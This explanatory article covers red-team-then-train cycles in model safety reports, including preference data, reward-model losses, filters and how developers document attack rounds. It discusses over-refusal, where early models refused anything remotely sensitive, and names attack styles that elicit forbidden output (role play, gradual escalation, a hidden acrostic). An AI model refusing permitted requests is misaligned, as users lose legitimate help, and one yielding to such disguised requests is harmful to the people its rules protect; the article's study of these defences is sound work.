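# Red-team-then-train cycles in frontier and open-weight model reports

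## What a red-team-then-train cycle is

A red-team-then-train cycle is a method for making a language model harder to misuse. The developer has people try to draw forbidden output from the model, records their attempts and the model's responses, trains the model further on that record, and then has people attack the new version. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have all published accounts of this practice. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) uses "red teaming" to mean both probing a model for harmful outputs and updating it to avoid them. Meta's reports use the term only for the attack. In that narrower sense, red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce output that its developer's rules forbid, and a red teamer is anyone who does this, including employees, contractors, crowdworkers and outside experts.

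### How a chat model is made

The cycle starts from a model that has gone through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 2, its 2023 open-weight model, on 2 trillion of these words and fragments (open-weight means that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it). After pretraining, a model can continue text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

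Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model that habit. People write prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that they stopped collecting such examples at 27,540. By then the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', and the team decided that annotators' time was better spent comparing answers.

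Comparisons feed the next stage. An annotator sees two replies to one prompt and marks the better or safer one; Meta gathered about 1.4 million of these labelled pairs, known as preference data. The pairs then train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score. (Anthropic's early papers call it a preference model.) Its basic training objective is to make this quantity small:

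loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected reply 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13. Training therefore makes the scores agree more closely with the annotators' choices. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two aims can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe.

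*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the preference pairs themselves. Its formula has the same form as the one above, but it replaces each score with a measure of how much more probable the reply has become under the model in training than under a frozen reference copy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens this to supervised learning. Meta adopted DPO for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less computing power than reinforcement learning on large models and gave better results. The Llama 3 team still trained a reward model, which picked the best of 10 to 30 candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning. Reward-model training and DPO both use pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, and red teamers can supply these pairs.

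### Violations, false refusals and checkpoints

A violation is a reply that raters judge to break the developer's content rules, and the violation rate is the share of replies to a given set of prompts that are violations. For example, three annotators rated each Llama 2 reply from 1 (severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and a reply counted as a violation if the majority rated it 1 or 2.

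Replies that broke no rule but were of little use got a 3 on that scale, so a low violation rate is weak evidence of a good model. Falcon, a rival open model, broke the rules on 3.88% of Meta's test prompts, slightly less than the 4.45% for the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Falcon achieved this lower rate by giving one- or two-sentence answers, and its average rating was much lower.

Developers therefore also track false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because of a misplaced safety concern. Declining something the model cannot do, such as joining a video call, does not count. To measure false refusals and train against them, developers write borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that look harmful. Meta's examples include a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

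A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. Red teamers attack one checkpoint, and the training that follows produces the next.

### The five steps

The further training in the cycle is called safety fine-tuning. It changes how a model that can already hold a conversation handles harmful requests. One pass through the cycle is called a round. To see how a round works, suppose a publisher offers a chatbot for readers of detective novels and gives it one rule, never to reveal the murderer.

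1. Red teamers attack a checkpoint. One of them asks outright who killed the colonel, and the model declines. She then asks for a letter of apology from the murderer to the colonel's widow. The model writes a touching letter and signs it with the butler's name.

2. Someone labels the results. This may be the red teamer herself, a separate rater or an automatic classifier. The label for the letter reads: violation, serious, obtained through a request for fiction. The direct question goes into the record too, as an attack that failed.

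3. The developer turns the record into training data. A transcript of a successful attack shows only what the model should not do, so someone has to supply a better reply, either by writing it or by choosing it from several that the model produces. Here the better reply is the same letter without a signature. The signed and unsigned letters form a preference pair. The developer also adds a few borderline prompts, such as a letter of apology from a guest who spilled the wine, so that the model does not learn to refuse letters altogether.

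4. The developer retrains the model on the new examples, mixed with ordinary ones, and saves the result as a new checkpoint.

5. Red teamers attack again. The request for a letter now produces an unsigned letter. A colleague asks for a poem about the weather at the manor in which the first letters of the lines spell the murderer's name, and the model obliges. The poem goes into the record, and the next round has its first entry.

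Developers divide the cycle into steps differently. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), which covers Microsoft's open-weight Phi-3 models, describes dataset curation, training with DPO, benchmarking, red teaming and "vulnerability identification", repeated over several rounds. This cycle starts with the data rather than the attack, and it uses a fixed set of test prompts as well as human attackers. Developers also differ in whether they turn a recorded attack into an example answer, a preference pair or a prompt for reinforcement learning when they train on it.

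### Why developers repeat it

Retraining changes which attacks work. Meta's red teamers saw this with Llama 2. Early versions produced unsafe content without indicating that it was a problem. Somewhat later versions responded that the topic was inappropriate but still provided the content, and the latest versions no longer did that either. An attack also stops being informative once it is in the training data. If the butler's letter attack fails on the new checkpoint, the model may have learned the general rule, or it may have learned only to be careful with letters. Red teamers need a new attack to find out which.

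The cycle comes from work on classifiers that sort messages into offensive and safe. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) borrowed a scheme from secure programming. Three times, they asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe, then retrained it on those messages. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 2.56 and then to 1.6, but rose to 2.89 once they could write replies that were offensive only in the context of a conversation.

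Keeping the reward model accurate is another reason to keep collecting data. A reward model learns from the replies of a particular version of the chat model, and Touvron and colleagues warn that its accuracy can fall quickly once training changes those replies. They collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest version before each new stage of tuning. A year earlier at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also retrained and redeployed their models roughly every week for about five weeks. The data from those weeks consist of 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none from red teaming, so this was not a weekly red-team cycle. The 44,000 red-team comparisons all came from earlier models.

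In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's red team recommend "break-fix cycles" over a single round, partly because a mitigation may introduce new risks. They do not expect the cycle to end. According to theoretical work they cite, for any output a model has some probability of producing, some long enough prompt will elicit it. On this view, safety training makes attacks take more effort, and the sensible aim is to make them take more effort than they are worth to the attacker.

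Some attacks keep working despite repeated training. During the development of Llama 3, asking for several tools at once, one of them for a forbidden purpose, worked on early checkpoints. Hypothetical scenarios, role play and gradual escalation kept working across checkpoints, particularly in combination. These are general ways of disguising a request, which may be why training on particular instances did less to stop them.

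### Training the model and filtering around it

A developer who wants fewer violations can leave the model alone and put a filter around it. The filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that inspects the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is such a filter, built by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to recognise 13 categories of hazard and the abuse of code-running tools. Meta measured what it added to the largest Llama 3 model, whose parameters stayed the same throughout. The changes for English are relative to the model on its own:

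| Where the filter sits | Change in violation rate | Change in false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| On prompts | −76% | +95% |
| On replies | −75% | +25% |
| On both | −86% | +102% |

In a hypothetical example, a model gives violating responses to 100 of 1,000 adversarial prompts and wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 borderline ones. Filtering both prompts and responses changes those counts to 14 and 101. Violations fall sharply without any training of the chat model, but wrongful refusals roughly double. Most of the added refusals come from screening prompts, because the filter has to predict harm that the model might never have produced.

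Readers of a report on a red-team cycle need to know whether the attackers faced a bare checkpoint or a product with a filter. If they attacked the bare checkpoint in the first round and the filtered product in the last, the fall in successful attacks combines the effects of training and the filter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* separates these effects by reporting results with and without Llama Guard, though two of the three competitors in its comparison were complete systems that Meta could access only from outside. The same red-team data can also improve both the model and the filter. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 partly on data it had collected for safety fine-tuning, so even an accurate report of progress between rounds may not show whether the model, the filter, or both improved.

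The difference matters for open-weight models because whoever downloads the model decides whether to run the filters. In materials summarised in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta advises developers to deploy Llama 4 inside a wider system with Llama Guard, Prompt Guard (which detects prompt attacks) and Code Shield (which checks for insecure code). Only the changes made in training come with the downloaded parameters, and users can alter those too by fine-tuning the model further. With a commercial product, by contrast, an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished system, and testing only the model will miss weaknesses in the databases, filters and other software connected to it, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out.

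### What a complete account of a round contains

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University list questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. For one round of the cycle, these questions reduce to six items, which published accounts seldom give in full.

- Who attacked. The number of people matters less than it seems: Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers, but about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. Expertise and recruitment belong here as well.
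- For how long. Feffer and colleagues observed that people with little time tend to return to whatever kind of harm is easiest to produce. Hours are also necessary for any rate of success per hour, such as Meta's γ.
- Which checkpoint the red teamers attacked, and which filters were running around it.
- What counted as success. In Anthropic's study the attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, whereas Meta's evaluation of Llama 2 took the majority verdict of three raters. The same transcripts could yield different success rates under the two rules.
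- What data entered training. Ganguli and colleagues state that comparisons from attacks on one model, a 52-billion-parameter version with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, trained the preference model behind their safer versions. That model drew 17,739 attacks, far more than any other in the study.
- The result on retest. This should cover the old attacks and new ones by people of similar skill with similar time, along with the false refusal rate before and after, since a model can pass any retest by refusing everything.

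## Who attacks, which version they get and how many rounds there are

The people who attack a model before its release are usually a mix of the developer's staff, paid contractors and outside specialists. Developers often publish how many people took part. They publish the hours spent less often, and some of the totals are public only through press reports.

### The attackers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model, and worked with more than 50 of them. It described the exercise in the system card (a public report on a model's safety testing and safeguards) attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The experts came from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI needed their knowledge to judge the model's replies as well as to elicit them, because it takes a chemist, for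 example, to tell whether instructions for making a toxic compound would work.

OpenAI acknowledged that this group leaned towards Western countries and highly educated people. Such a bias affects the whole cycle, because developers mostly train against failures that someone has found. A tester in San Francisco may not recognize a slur that is obvious to a reader in Lagos, in which case it never enters the training data.

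Meta assembled a larger and more mixed group for Llama 2. It included more than 350 employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors, whose backgrounds ranged from election fraud to creative writing. Meta gave them definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then divided them into subteams that each focused on one kind of risk or attack. This division probably made them less likely to keep returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, a habit noted by Feffer and colleagues. After each conversation, the red teamer rated its riskiness on a five-point scale. These ratings were separate from the annotators' ratings that Meta used for its violation rates. The red teamers always sought replies in English, although they wrote some prompts in other languages.

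OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can hold a spoken conversation (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). They spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries, so the group was less limited by geography than the one for GPT-4. Their self-reported specialities ranged from child safety and law to steganography, the hiding of messages inside other material. Nearly every speciality on OpenAI's list is an academic subject or a profession, so the group may still have been limited by education.

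Meta also added languages to its red teaming after Llama 2. The Llama 3 red team included specialists in cybersecurity, specialists in attacks on machine-learning systems, and multilingual staff who had worked on harmful content in particular regional markets. Meta describes the same kind of team in its Llama 4 model card.

Other developers get part of this work from regular suppliers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company hires people through data-work platforms to compare replies, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing. Anthropic had also used crowdworkers in its 2022 study. OpenAI engaged four private red-teaming organisations to attack the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that such firms work with OpenAI across several launches, which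 gives them time to learn its policies and refine their methods. They combine human attackers with automated ones. However, a firm that works with a developer for a long time may overlook the same weakness in successive models, while a newcomer might notice it.

Google has said less about individual testers. In its first report on the Gemini models, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Gemini A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models*, the company described outside groups that designed their own tests, some structured and some free-form, and reported periodically to Google DeepMind. Specialist teams inside the company did ongoing red teaming. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of how developers document their AI agents, quotes Google's statement that "trust and safety teams and external raters" red-team the Gemini app, and notes that Google did not name the outsiders. In December 2025, Google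 DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the partners that had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

### The version under attack

GPT-4's experts worked on early versions of the model and on later ones with some of the safety measures in place. OpenAI gives a fuller record for GPT-4o. Its outside red teamers had access to successive versions from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

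| Phase | Red teamers | Version | What went in and came out | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints | Audio and text in; audio and text out | One exchange |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety measures | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | One or more exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safety measures | Audio, images and text in; the same out | Several exchanges |
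| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, used through the iPhone app | Audio and video in; audio out | Several exchanges, in real time |

The headcounts add up to 170, so if the total was not far above 100, many people took part in more than one phase. Testing of the version for software developers was still going on when OpenAI published the card in August.

This is an unusually complete account of who attacked what, but comparing the phases would be a poor way to measure progress. Between the first phase and the last, OpenAI changed the model, the number of attackers, the kinds of input and the length of the conversations, and moved the attackers from an internal tool to the app. If fewer attacks succeeded in June than in March, nobody could attribute the difference to training alone. The design makes more sense as exploration, and OpenAI did ask its red teamers to look for unexpected capabilities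 and new risks as well as to test the safety measures.

The version red teamers get can affect which failures they find. During testing, OpenAI observed that GPT-4o on rare occasions answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI trained the model on examples that used only its approved voices, and added a separate classifier that ends the conversation if the model's speech does not match the approved voice. The tendency remained after training, so OpenAI relies on the classifier to catch it. A red teamer testing the model without the classifier could therefore still find this failure, while one using the finished app should hear only an interruption.

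The same issue arises in a different form in Anthropic's cards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of them for the vetted users of Mythos. During training it also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training (its name for safety fine-tuning), without it, or both. An evaluator who attacked both could see what the training had contributed, much as an attacker in a red-team cycle can by comparing two checkpoints.

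Anthropic reports results for the final versions of its models unless it notes otherwise, so its published scores don't show what happened between rounds. Scores can also differ with the setting. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. It handled harmful requests better when Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, where it receives additional safety instructions.

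An attacker who targets Claude Fable may get a reply from a different model. According to the system card for the previous generation, Claude Fable 5 hands a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when classifiers detect cybersecurity work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for the company's newest generally available flagship, in which Opus 4.8 takes over most flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 takes over flagged biology requests. A harmless reply to an attack may therefore reflect the classifier and the older model, in which case it provides no evidence about Fable's own training.

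The four firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra tested the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI gave them "grey-box" access, which let them see what ordinary users cannot, such as the stage at which the system blocked an attack. OpenAI's internal red teamers often also had access to the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such access helps attackers make more progress per hour, so success rates from these tests would overstate what an outsider could achieve in the same time.

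The firms found no jailbreak (a prompt or technique that gets round a model's refusals) that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to produce content that the policies forbid and leave the model competent enough to carry out the task, because some jailbreaks produce poor-quality answers. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measured that competence with the ExploitBench benchmark.

OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and the company added measures against them. This is compatible with the outside firms finding none, because the internal searchers had more information and a jailbreak can produce some forbidden help without meeting the criteria OpenAI applied to the firms' findings. Still, the firms' result is weaker evidence than it seems, since attackers with better access did find jailbreaks.

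### Hours and rounds

According to the cybersecurity news outlet SC Media, an OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5, released in August 2025, underwent about 5,000 hours of red teaming, roughly equal to two and a half people working full-time for a year. The same article reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken the model. For Claude Fable 5, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports more than 1,000 hours of red teaming, which produced a handful of successful jailbreaks.

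OpenAI's fivefold total does not show that it tested its model five times as hard, because the hours may cover different harms, levels of access and amounts of automation. A single total also does not show how many of the hours came before the last round of training. Automated attacks make comparison harder still. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours of processor time on a standard chip. This estimate covers running the model under attack but not the models that wrote the attacks.

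Developers are also often vague about how many rounds they ran. OpenAI reports "multiple rounds" for GPT-4. Over several months, Meta's red teamers attacked each new version of Llama 2 as it became available inside the company, which is close to a pure red-team-then-train cycle.

For Llama 3, Meta held recurring exercises organised by capability. Red teamers first looked for risks in individual capabilities, such as handling long documents, conversing in several languages or using tools, and then in combinations of them. This order suits a model that is gaining new abilities, because each ability can fail in its own ways. But to learn whether training fixed the failures found with long documents, red teamers have to test long documents again, because a later exercise on tool use doesn't check for those failures.

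Frequent releases limit what human testers can do between one model and the next. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's safety documents, dates the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 21 July 2026, the one for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 13 August and the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September. OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-4o lasted almost four months. A campaign that long could not fit between two of these Flash models, but it could run alongside several of them, with findings from one version used in a later one. A round of testing would then span several releases, and each model's card would cover only part of the cycle.

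### Three rounds on GPT-Live

The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's clearest recent account of successive rounds. It covers GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Internal and external red teamers working in several languages attacked the models before any safety training, then completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. To test the training itself, they worked without the released product's protections, which check speech during the conversation and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

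This design avoids two weaknesses of the GPT-4o phases. The first round provided a real baseline, and the red teamers worked without the product's filters, so the filters cannot explain any improvement. The red teamers tried a wide range of things, including childlike speech, scams, requests to identify a speaker and distorted audio. The baseline showed that the models already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI did not need to do much there. It gave priority to sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on the model for support.

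OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its measures as "robust", but it gives no headcount, hours or success rates for any of the three rounds. "Robust" could mean that every attack failed, that most did, or that the red teamers ran out of time before they found a way through. Even a rough share of successful attacks from each round would let readers tell whether the extra training made a large improvement or a small one.

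The card's other results are only indirect evidence. OpenAI tested the finished models on recordings from real users, which it had selected because its previous voice models did not yet give ideal responses in such cases. The new models generally did as well as their predecessors or better. However, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, against 0.88 for the earlier model, and GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.95 on sexual content, against 0.97. Neither difference was statistically significant, and these scores compare the new models with their predecessors, not with the untrained baseline. They do not contradict OpenAI's conclusion, but both drops are in areas that OpenAI had singled out after the first round, where the red teamers' own numbers would be most useful.

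### Training, evaluation or a launch decision

A second round of attacks is a retest only if the developer acted on the findings from the first. After the Llama 2 exercises, Meta added recorded conversations directly to the data for further training. OpenAI used the GPT-4o findings mainly for measurement. It created several new quantitative tests in response to them and sometimes reused the recorded attacks to check whether a safety measure worked across different voices. In some cases, it also generated artificial training data to target a weakness the red teamers had found.

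How red-team findings were used in training is harder to trace for GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld details of how it built its datasets and trained the model, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can learn who the experts were and what kinds of problems they worked on, but not what proportion of the safety data came from them.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI asked the private firms for complete records of their attacks so that its staff could reproduce each one and fix the weakness. This resembles the red-team-then-train cycle, but the card calls the fixes "remediation", which can mean new training, a stricter classifier or both. OpenAI did train Astra against jailbreaks, largely with automated attackers. The harder requests it used to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, came partly from human red teamers' attacks.

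Anthropic describes different uses for different testers. The crowdworkers "help improve our models", in the words of Anthropic, and adversarial testing is one of their tasks, so at least some of their attacks feed back into development. Outside evaluators contribute to the company's judgement of how dangerous a model is and to its decision whether to launch. That is a serious use of their findings, but nothing in it requires another round: the company can read an evaluator's report, decide that the risk is acceptable and release the model unchanged. Another Anthropic card, from June 2026, places external red teaming and a live bug bounty, in which people can earn rewards for reporting flaws, among its evaluations of prompt injection. (In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page.)

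Google's first Gemini report said that weaknesses found by its internal red teams could help the company reduce risks and improve its evaluations. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, criticised Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro for omitting details such as red-teaming results. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, he suggested that Google might not have finished safety testing before it released the model, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to all users.

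In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, Google DeepMind notes that the safety figures come from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming". It repeats the note in the August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. People may still have attacked these models by hand, but the published percentages only show how a model's scores have risen or fallen, so readers cannot tell from them how human attackers fared.

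A reader may have to go back through several documents to find out how Google tested a given model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers to the 3.7 Flash card for its evaluation approach, and that card refers to the one for 3.6 Flash. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card likewise refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Sharing one description avoids repetition when models appear three weeks apart, but it suits a red-team cycle less well than a method that stays the same, because the attackers, their targets and the number of rounds can change with every release.

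## How recorded attacks become training data

Before a developer can train on a recorded attack, a person or a model has to judge what the attacked model should have written. Developers have described four ways of adding that judgement: a person writes a good reply, a person compares replies, a model judges instead of a person, or the developer uses the attack as a starting point for gathering new data. Meta used all four for Llama 2.

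### Example answers

For Llama 2's first safety data, the same annotator wrote both the attack and the answer. Meta's instructions listed risk categories and attack styles. The categories were crime, hateful or harmful activity (including self-harm and eating disorders), and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. The styles included false premises, misspellings, metaphor, role play and languages other than English. Working through combinations of the two makes it harder for annotators to keep writing the same attack.

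The annotator then wrote the reply that the model should have given. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. One annotator wrote a prompt asking for a brutal "roast" of the user, with swearing, and then a reply that declined and recommended constructive feedback instead. Some people would call that request harmless, and the example shows how a model learns an annotator's view of what counts as harm along with the wording.

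During training, the model assigns a probability to each successive word fragment of the annotator's answer, and the loss for that fragment is the negative logarithm of the probability. A fragment with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the total loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this total. Meta set the loss on the prompt to zero, so the model learned to answer attacks without also learning to write them. The resulting model can already give a reasonable reply to many attacks.

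Meta stopped collecting these safety examples after a few thousand, much as it had with general ones, because the model's own replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Touvron and colleagues also found that the quality of annotators' answers varied a good deal, and a model that imitates them learns from the poor answers as well as the good ones. People are more consistent when they compare two replies, and they can recognise better answers than they can write. The examples were still useful for the next stage, because comparing two replies teaches the model little about good behaviour if both are bad.

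### Preference pairs

In Anthropic's 2022 red teaming, crowdworkers produced preference data while they attacked the model. After each message, the interface showed the attacker two replies, and the conversation continued from the one the attacker picked as more harmful. Ganguli and colleagues showed two replies because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so the attacker gets twice as many chances to see a harmful one, and because each choice produces a labelled pair. For training, Anthropic reversed the attacker's choice and treated the rejected reply as the preferred one.

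A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues discarded those in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Neither team defined "harmful" for the workers. When Anthropic's researchers labelled a sample of comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The labels are clearly noisy, though the sample mixed helpfulness and red-team data, so agreement on attacks alone could be higher or lower.

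Reward-model training minimises −log σ(gap), known as the pairwise loss, where the gap is the preferred reply's score minus the other's. The term σ(gap) is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice. The slope of the loss, 1 − σ(gap), determines how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart:

| Gap in scores | Probability given to the person's choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
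|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Collecting more examples of an attack that the reward model already scores correctly is a poor use of red teamers' time. If the reward model scores the unsigned letter 4 points above the signed one, another thousand pairs of letters will hardly change it. The poem whose first letters spell the murderer's name may start with a gap of −2, because the reward model scores it as pleasant verse about the weather. A pair built from that poem then gives a training signal more than forty times as strong as a pair of letters does.

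Meta changed the formula for Llama 2 to take account of how strongly annotators felt:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

In one version, the margin m was 1 when the annotator called the chosen reply "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 when the two replies were nearly equal. If the replies' scores differ by 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. When Meta tested this on its helpfulness reward model, accuracy rose only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on the most clear-cut pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall.

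### Llama 2's safety reward model

Meta's annotators also wrote attacks and compared replies, but they chose the safest one. They also recorded whether each reply was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the preferred reply was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta threw out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one.

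More than a third of the data could therefore train the reward model only to pick the less bad of two unsafe replies. This helps with ranking, but a developer also needs to know whether a reply is acceptable at all. Meta added a loss term that trained the reward model to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. With this term, the share of unsafe replies it caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its ranking accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

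Meta trained this reward model on all of its own safety comparisons and on Anthropic's published red-team comparisons, which came from attacks on Anthropic's models. Helpfulness data made up a tenth of the mixture and improved the reward model's accuracy on pairs in which both replies were safe.

### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses the attacks a second time, as bare prompts for the chat model to answer. Bai and colleagues had 137,000 prompts from their comparisons and another 369,000 that a language model had written after seeing about ten good human examples. From the reward model's score they subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the original model:

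total reward = score − λ × drift

Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved. The penalty matters because a reward model makes mistakes, and without the penalty the chat model may learn to produce replies that score well but read badly. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, at only 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

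Meta had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used the safety score if annotators had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe reply, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the replies below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. The model could therefore be rewarded for helping with an attack that nobody had tagged.

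For the early versions, Meta used a simpler procedure called rejection sampling, which it later used for Llama 3 as well. It generated several replies to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one the reward model scored highest. All of these replies came from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained the smaller models on them too. After training four versions this way, Meta added reinforcement learning to the procedure.

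### The trouble with choosing the worse reply

Whether the worker marks the better reply or the worse one makes no difference for a single pair, but it affects how the conversation continues. Suppose a reader asks the detective chatbot for the murderer's letter and sees one reply that leaves out the name and one that hints at it. Under Anthropic's 2022 rule, the attacker chooses the hint and the next two replies follow from it, so nobody sees how the conversation would have continued after the reply that left out the name.

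Bai and colleagues concluded that this had held back their training. Beyond the first exchange, the data contained examples of what to avoid but none of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains its objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan.

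They partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have attackers choose the best reply in future. In early trials of that approach, workers found it confusing to provoke the model while rewarding its good behaviour, and made labelling errors. Meta later asked Llama 2's annotators to do both, with written guidelines on what a safe reply should contain.

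For GPT-4, OpenAI had workers rank several replies from best to worst. Some of these workers were trying to get round the behaviour that OpenAI wanted. Ranking four replies to one attack gives six pairwise comparisons, more than the single comparison from choosing between two replies. According to OpenAI, training on the data made GPT-4 more robust but did not fully solve jailbreaks. OpenAI did not publish the number of rankings or a measurement of how much they helped.

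### Collecting again from the improved model

Bai and colleagues had a particular reason for their weekly retraining. Their reward models were less reliable among high-scoring replies, because few of the replies in the data were that good. They called their remedy iterated online training:

1. Train the best chat model possible with the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers talk to that model and compare its replies.
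3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model on the mixture.
4. Train a new chat model with the new reward model, and return to step 2.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies more alike, which would leave the workers with little to compare. The team therefore gave them several versions of the model at once.

A controlled experiment supports the method. The team trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage, and another on the same number drawn equally from the early, middle and latest stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The training settings were also the same, so the difference came from the stages at which the comparisons were collected. The comparisons also became harder, with the final reward model predicting the workers' choices 74% of the time on the earliest data and 67% on the latest.

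However, the experiment used only helpfulness data, where a better model produces better replies to compare. Its result could plausibly apply to attacks too, but in red teaming the model may have learned to refuse nearly everything, and comparing two refusals teaches it little. The usefulness of new data then depends mainly on whether the attackers find something new.

Meta ran a loop of this kind for Llama 2, using 14 weekly batches of combined safety and helpfulness data that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. As the models improved, annotators more often judged two replies to be nearly equal. Meta trained its third RLHF model (one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback) only on replies from the second, and the third was worse at writing rhyming poems. After that, Meta included the best replies from all earlier versions. A developer who trains only on the newest round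 of attacks could lose earlier gains in the same way, including defences against old attacks.

### Keeping the attacks and replacing the judges

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and a change in the developer's rules can make old ones wrong. If the publisher of the detective chatbot starts allowing hints about the murderer, someone has to relabel every pair that involves a hint. Developers can avoid this by keeping the attacks and having a model judge the replies.

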